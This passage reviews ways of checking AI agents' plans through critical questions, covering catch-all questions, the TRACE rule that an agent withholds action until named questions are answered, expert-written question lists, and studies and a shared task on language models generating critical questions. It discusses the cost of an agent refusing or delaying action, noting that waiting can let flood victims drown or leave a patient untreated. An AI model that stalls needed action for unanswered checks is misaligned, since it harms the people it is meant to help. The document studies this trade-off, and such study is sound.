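If a catch-all question such as "Is there any other reason against the plan?" concerns an assumption, the proponent has to show that there is no other reason. Nobody can show this for an ordinary decision, so a critic could block any plan just by asking. If the question concerns an exception, the critic has to name the other reason, which he was free to do anyway. The question may still remind a human critic to keep looking, but a program that knows only the reasons covered by its other questions will find nothing new.

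Blair gives a reason not to let the bare question block a plan. In a passage that Godden and Walton quote, he considers someone who accepts the evidence for a conclusion and cannot name any condition that would defeat it, but still refuses to accept the conclusion. This person must believe that such a condition exists without having evidence for it, which Blair calls pragmatically inconsistent. His point is convincing for someone who has looked carefully for objections, but less so for an agent with a short list, whose failure to find an objection is weak evidence that there isn't one.

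An agent can find a question missing from the list by asking somebody else a catch-all question. Before installing the cameras, for instance, the agent could ask the people who live nearby whether they see any other problem. One of them would probably mention privacy. However, somebody has to read each plan closely, and people who approve hundreds of routine plans may stop doing so.

### Refusing to act without answers

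A stricter default is to do nothing until certain questions have good answers. In *TRACE*, an agent may not carry out a plan without a record that includes a verdict, and the system that controls the plan must never treat an incomplete record as acceptance. If the decisive evidence is unavailable, the default is to withhold the action.

*TRACE* illustrates the rule with an invented example of a flood rescue. A model confidently predicts that a plan will succeed, but its own scores indicate that the prediction has little support and the situation is unusual. The decision is therefore recorded as deferred, with a request for one limited observation, which a drone makes. The agent then revises the claim and clears a different route. *TRACE* leaves tests of the method to future work.

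The rule deals with unanswered questions on the list, not with questions missing from it. In the flood example, the agent knows what it needs to find out. But if its list had no question about whether the prediction was reliable, it could fill in every entry on the record and proceed with the original plan without noticing that a question was missing.

Waiting can also do harm. People in a flood may drown while the drone is in the air, and a patient at risk of a blood clot remains at risk while agents look for an answer about aspirin. If the agents refuse to act, they are in effect choosing to do nothing for the patient, which is one of the three options they were supposed to compare. A designer who requires answers about side effects before the agents give a drug should also require them to ask what will happen if they give none.

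Suppose an extra check would prevent a fatal mistake in 2 of 100 similar rescues, but the delay would lead to a death in 5. The agent would save more people by acting without the check. If the delay led to a death in only 1, it should check first. *TRACE* bases its stopping rules partly on the value of information, a decision-theory measure of how much an answer is expected to improve a decision. Past rescues might provide the figures for a known question. Nobody can collect them for a question nobody has thought of, although records of earlier plans could show how often unexpected problems turned up.

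How much delay is acceptable also depends on who is going to act. In *TRACE*, the verdict on a plan is advice about the evidence, not permission to carry it out, so two systems can read the same record and act differently. A system that controls something dangerous may hold the plan or refer it to a person, while one with less at stake may go ahead. The person may also notice questions missing from the list.

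| Default | Does it find the missing question? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the discussion open | Only if someone thinks of it in time | Delay |
| Allow the discussion to reopen | Often only after some harm | Harm that nobody can undo |
| Ask a catch-all question | Only if whoever answers it thinks of more | Careful attention to every plan |
| Require answers to named questions | No | Harm from not acting |

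### Questions written by domain experts

Experts can sometimes supply the missing question. A doctor who reviewed the list for the aspirin case might add "Does the patient have a history of gastritis and, if so, is an acid-reducing drug available?" A program can use this more easily than a general question about side effects because it names the facts to look up. The question may also draw the designer's attention to the link between aspirin and acidity. The program needs that link to infer that the gastritis matters.

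Expert knowledge is especially suited to this task if Godden and Walton are right that critical questions test for the typical ways arguments fail. Someone who has treated many patients will know how treatments typically go wrong, but may be no better than anyone else at foreseeing an unusual failure, such as a bad reaction to a new drug. Somebody also has to keep the questions up to date as medicine changes.

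Experts in the same field may also overlook the same things. Road engineers who wrote a list for speed cameras would probably include accidents, traffic and cost, but they might not think of privacy. Adding more engineers would help less than adding a lawyer, or a driver who objects to the cameras. Another difficulty with a narrow list is that the agent has to recognise when a decision falls outside the list's field.

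*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) provides some evidence about how reliably experts judge individual questions. Journalists and fact-checkers who specialise in misinformation reviewed questions about debate texts. They decided whether each question could be used to undermine an argument in the text, then classified it as useful, unhelpful or invalid, and gave reasons if they thought it wasn't useful.

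Calvo Figueras and Agerri revised the instructions with the reviewers' help before a third round of testing. In that round, agreement between two reviewers reached 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Experts with the same instructions can thus still disagree fairly often about whether a question is worth asking, though doctors judging questions about a single drug might agree more. The reviewers only assessed existing questions, so the result doesn't show how well they would find missing ones.

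### An early comparison with language models

Language models can propose questions without anyone having to foresee the particular decision. *Critical Questions Generation*, an earlier study by the same two researchers, compared this approach with Walton's lists. They took 21 contributions to debates, 10 from the 2016 US presidential election and 11 from the BBC programme *Moral Maze*. These contained 60 arguments that others had already classified by scheme. The researchers discarded 9 that they couldn't fit to their own schemes, then filled in the templates for the other 51 and obtained 129 questions.

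They also asked two language models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, for critical questions about the same texts and got 495 candidates. They removed those irrelevant to the text and matched the rest to individual arguments where they could. They counted a question with no counterpart among Walton's as valid only if an answer to it could make the argument less acceptable.

Only 137 of the 495 candidates (28 per cent) passed. Some applied to more than one argument, so the comparison uses 207 question-argument pairs.

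| Subject of the question | From Walton's schemes | From language models | Model questions matching a scheme question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 31 | 55 | 17 |
| Relation between premises and conclusion | 35 | 43 | 10 |
| Consequences | 14 | 35 | 19 |
| Definitions | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Exceptions | 23 | 7 | 5 |
| Source | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Other | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Several model questions can match the same scheme question, which is why there are 19 matches for consequences but only 14 scheme questions. The study reports 52 matches overall, although the figures by subject add up to 54. With either total, about three quarters of the valid model questions were missing from the scheme-based set, and more than half of the scheme questions matched no model question. If either set had been nearly complete, it would have contained almost everything valid in the other.

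The models mainly added questions about definitions, which can help with plans too. If the government's goal is to make road deaths "acceptable", someone should ask how many deaths that allows. But clarifying the goal doesn't show how the plan would affect privacy.

It is harder to tell what the models added for practical reasoning. Only 6 of the original 60 arguments used that scheme, and the study doesn't give separate results for them. The lack of any overlap on alternatives may not mean that the models added questions about alternative actions, since one of their published questions is about alternative explanations for why money did not flow into industry.

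The relevance rules also excluded some questions that might help in checking a plan. The researchers rejected 50 candidates for introducing new concepts or topics, which might reflect a model's biases. This makes sense for a study of how well models analyse a given text. But if Nadia says only that she wants to know what her flatmate thinks and that she could find out by reading the diary, privacy is a new concept, so a question about it could count as irrelevant even though it identifies what is wrong with the plan.

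### Larger datasets and a competition

For their 2025 benchmark, Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 texts and nearly 5,000 questions, which again came from both Walton's templates and a language model. The expert reviewers classified 61 per cent of the questions as useful, 23 per cent as unhelpful and 16 per cent as invalid. The rule against new concepts remained, and a question was also invalid if it was general enough to apply to any text, so a catch-all question would fail.

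They then tested 11 language models by having each write three questions per text. A model's score is the percentage of its questions that count as useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average score, 56.65%. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

They are probably too low even for those models, because of how the scoring works. An automatic method finds the most similar question in a reference set and gives the new question the same label. The reference set is itself incomplete, and a question with no match in it counts as not useful, however good it is. To reduce this problem, Calvo Figueras and Agerri added 1,326 questions from a competition whose organisers had checked the entries by hand.

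*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes that competition. Thirteen teams each submitted three questions for each of 34 texts. The winning system, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, used the language model GPT-4o to write eight candidate questions per text and select the best three. It scored 67.6, compared with 52.9 for the better of the organisers' two simple baselines.

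The eventual winner scored 50.0 under automatic scoring, behind another team. The organisers then judged the unmatched questions by hand, which raised its number of useful questions from 51 to 69. The 18 added questions had no sufficiently close match in the reference set, which had about 24 questions per text. Some may only have been worded differently, but the result suggests a language model can find useful questions missing from a fairly long list.

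Three of the four best teams in the competition used argument schemes. Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that schemes help models write more useful questions but make the questions less varied. The winning team required only half of its candidate questions to be connected to a scheme. For checking plans, too, it seems sensible for designers to add to scheme-based lists rather than replace them, since the scheme-based questions cover familiar problems and the others may reveal new ones.

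A system can get full marks with three useful questions even if it omits the most serious objection, so a high score wouldn't show that it had covered everything important. Someone checking a plan needs that objection more than three good questions about minor problems. The published results also aren't broken down by scheme, so they don't show how well the systems would do on practical reasoning.

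### From generated questions to checked plans

Before an agent can rely on generated questions, it needs a way to decide which matter. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked language models to classify questions without a reference set, agreement with human judgements never exceeded 0.1. Yet every team in the competition that used a separate step to classify or rank its questions reported an improvement. Choosing the better questions from a group may be easier than deciding whether a single question is good enough.

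An agent that must answer every generated question before acting will waste time on irrelevant ones, and may reject a good plan because it can't answer them. If it can ignore any question, it may ignore the one about privacy. A reasonable compromise is to let generated questions prompt a search for evidence but not block a plan by themselves. In Walton and Godden's terms, the agent would treat them as weak questions until it found support for an objection.

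An agent also needs to be able to use the answer. A program built on a transition model can't use a question about privacy if privacy isn't one of its values. A language model can at least consider the question in ordinary words, but it may get the answer wrong. *TRACE* warns that when a model evaluates its own reasoning, its answers come from much the same learned patterns as the reasoning did, so agreement between them may be weak evidence about the world. Using a different model to ask the questions might help. The team that came third in the competition combined questions from three models, but did so to improve its score, not to check a plan.

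Calvo Figueras and Agerri leave it to future work to test whether automated reasoning improves when a system uses critical questions as intermediate steps. *TRACE* proposes using Walton's questions when deciding whether to approve an agent's plan, but reports no results on whether this improves decisions.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) adapts the winning system for a chatbot that helps students revise their essays. One part generates questions about weaknesses in an essay, and another selects one for discussion, giving high priority to questions the student can answer without outside research. That priority suits a writing exercise, but a designer who wanted to check plans would have to change it. In the aspirin case, for example, someone has to check whether the hospital has an acid-reducing drug, because the agents can't find that out by thinking harder about their argument.
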